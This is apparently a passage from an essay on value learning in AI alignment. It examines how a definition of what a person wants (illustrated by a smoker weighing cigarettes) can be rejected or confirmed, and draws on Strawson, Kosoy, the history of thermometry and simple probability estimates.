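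The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a concept doesn't solve problems about the original and may just change the subject. This is hardly a worry with temperature, since people can go on using "warm" as before, but it is a serious one when an AI system acts on the new concept. If a designer's exact substitute for "what she wants" gives no weight to privacy, the system will sacrifice her privacy, whatever the phrase meant before. Similarity to the original concept therefore matters far more here than in physics, and judging it requires judgements about what she wants. One commenter on Armstrong's research suggested aiming to model people as they want to be modelled. This standard is attractive, but it still relies on the concept of wanting.

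Kosoy's method in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lies between explication and ordinary science. It builds a theory from plausible assumptions, then treats the theory's richness, connections to other fields, explanatory power and usefulness as evidence that it is on the right track. Kosoy justifies expected utility this way, citing von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as one piece of evidence and the work that depends on expected utility, such as control theory and game theory, as a more important one. On this view, disputing a single axiom misses the point, and a critic should offer a better theory or a concrete problem that the current one can't solve.

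A theory of people's values would face similar checks. Kosoy would ask whether it satisfies intuitive desiderata, compare it with cognitive science, and see what it implies about the edge cases that confuse philosophers. Kosoy expects a correct theory to become a source of intuition about such cases, much as people came to rely on thermometers to judge heat. A wrong theory will fail somewhere, and researchers will learn from where it fails.

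Fruitfulness is a sensible test of a framework, but it helps less in judging what the framework returns for a particular person. Control theory and game theory work with any utility function, so their success is no evidence about whether the smoker's function favours cigarettes. Fruitfulness also helps little if a reversed version of the same theory would be just as fruitful.

Kosoy responds to the circularity problem by saying that normative questions already presuppose that people have values, at least roughly. This is a good answer to someone who denies that people want anything, but it doesn't tell us which values people have, since they have well-defined values under both the hyperbolic account and its reversal.

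### Why rejecting is easier than confirming

A definition of utility is easier to reject than to confirm. One clear error is enough to reject it, but confirming it requires it to be right in every case it will decide. Similarly, Regnault needed only one weak premise to reject mercury thermometers, while nobody could have confirmed air thermometers without a theory of heat.

Suppose a definition ranks ten outcomes, with no ties. There are 3,628,800 possible rankings, and one agreed premise, such as "she would rather keep her sight than win a free lunch", eliminates half of them. A tester who compares outcomes in pairs may need 22 or more such premises to single out the right ranking, because 21 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about 2.1 million rankings. If each premise is 95% likely to be true and their errors are independent, the chance that all 22 are true is about 32%. Assuming a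 particular planner would settle many comparisons at once, but that premise would be far more controversial.

Rejecting a definition also requires assumptions. Cronbach and Meehl list three ways to interpret a failed prediction: the measure may be bad, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested the prediction properly. If the smoker hears the bad news about her lungs and smokes anyway, a defender of the hyperbolic account can say that she didn't believe the news. So a tester should use premises that depend on as few other assumptions as possible.

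A few weak premises rule out four of the accounts of the smoker. If she wants something, the indifferent account is wrong. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the greedy one is wrong. If people don't generally pick what they like least, the anti-greedy and reversed hyperbolic accounts are both wrong. Observation can't prove these premises, but hardly anyone would dispute them.

Rejecting noisy rationality requires a different premise. If the smoker disowns her evening cigarettes whenever someone asks her, at any time of day, when she is rested, informed and under no pressure, then she would not endorse "smoke more". This premise does little more than explain what "endorse" means, so if a definition is meant to capture endorsement, rejecting it on this basis is about as safe as any rejection in the subject.

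Confirming the hyperbolic account requires assuming much more: that she weighs the future by exactly the assumed formula, that the pleasure of 4 and the harm of 12 include everything that matters to her, such as her friend's company, and that craving distorts her view of what she wants without changing what she wants. The rejections above leave one rival account, on which she really wants to quit in the morning, really wants to smoke in the evening, and merely changes her mind about which wish to regret. Rejecting it requires assuming that her calmer judgement also reflects what she wants in the evening. Many people would accept this assumption about nicotine, but fewer would accept it about falling in love.

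So the asymmetry helps most against definitions that nearly everyone would find absurd. Where reasonable people disagree, weak premises are no longer enough to reject a definition. Alexandrova (2018) offers three rules for claims that mix facts and values. Researchers should uncover the value judgements in their methods, check whether the claims hold up when people disagree about those judgements, and consult the people concerned. Applying these rules to a utility definition would show which rejections rest on widely shared premises and which rest only on the tester's own.

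### Whether the tests support one another

Each test needs a different premise, so passing several can make up for doubts about each premise, but not for doubts about a premise they all share. Suppose a definition passes four tests, each conclusive if its premise is true and uninformative if it is false. If each premise is 70% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that at least one test is conclusive is 1 − 0.3⁴, about 99%. If all four tests also depend on a shared premise that is independently 90% likely, the chance falls to about 89%, and adding more tests of this kind could never raise it above 90%.

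One common premise is that the person has something like a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a cluster of views behind most alignment work, including that rational agents maximise expected utility and that an AI system serving one person should satisfy her preferences as far as possible. If these views are wrong, a definition could pass all six tests and still be only the best approximation of what she wants that a utility function can give. Kosoy's bet that this approximation is good enough may well be right for ordinary decisions, but it is riskier for a system that acts on small differences in the function.

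The other common premise is that people are good at recognising mistakes. The tester relies on it when choosing a planner, the smoker when she says she doesn't really want to smoke, and onlookers when they recognise temptation. In everyday matters, agreement between these judgements is useful evidence because they fail for different reasons. The smoker may want to please the tester, onlookers may not know her, and the tester may prefer a tidy theory.

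The history of thermometry offers a more cautious comparison for unfamiliar cases. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns, far above the range of mercury thermometers, by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or using the expansion of air. Chang, whom NYU's slides quote, found each of their standards as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and wrote that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other." Their agreement was a real strength because cooling and the expansion of air are different physical processes and were unlikely to mislead in the same way.

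Different tests of a utility definition can share the same error when a person faces something like a pill that permanently removes craving. The smoker, her doctor, the onlookers and the tester would all judge the pill by the same everyday sense of what counts as a mistake, which didn't evolve for such cases. If that sense is wrong about the pill, it will probably mislead them all in the same direction, and their agreement would be little better evidence than one person's opinion.
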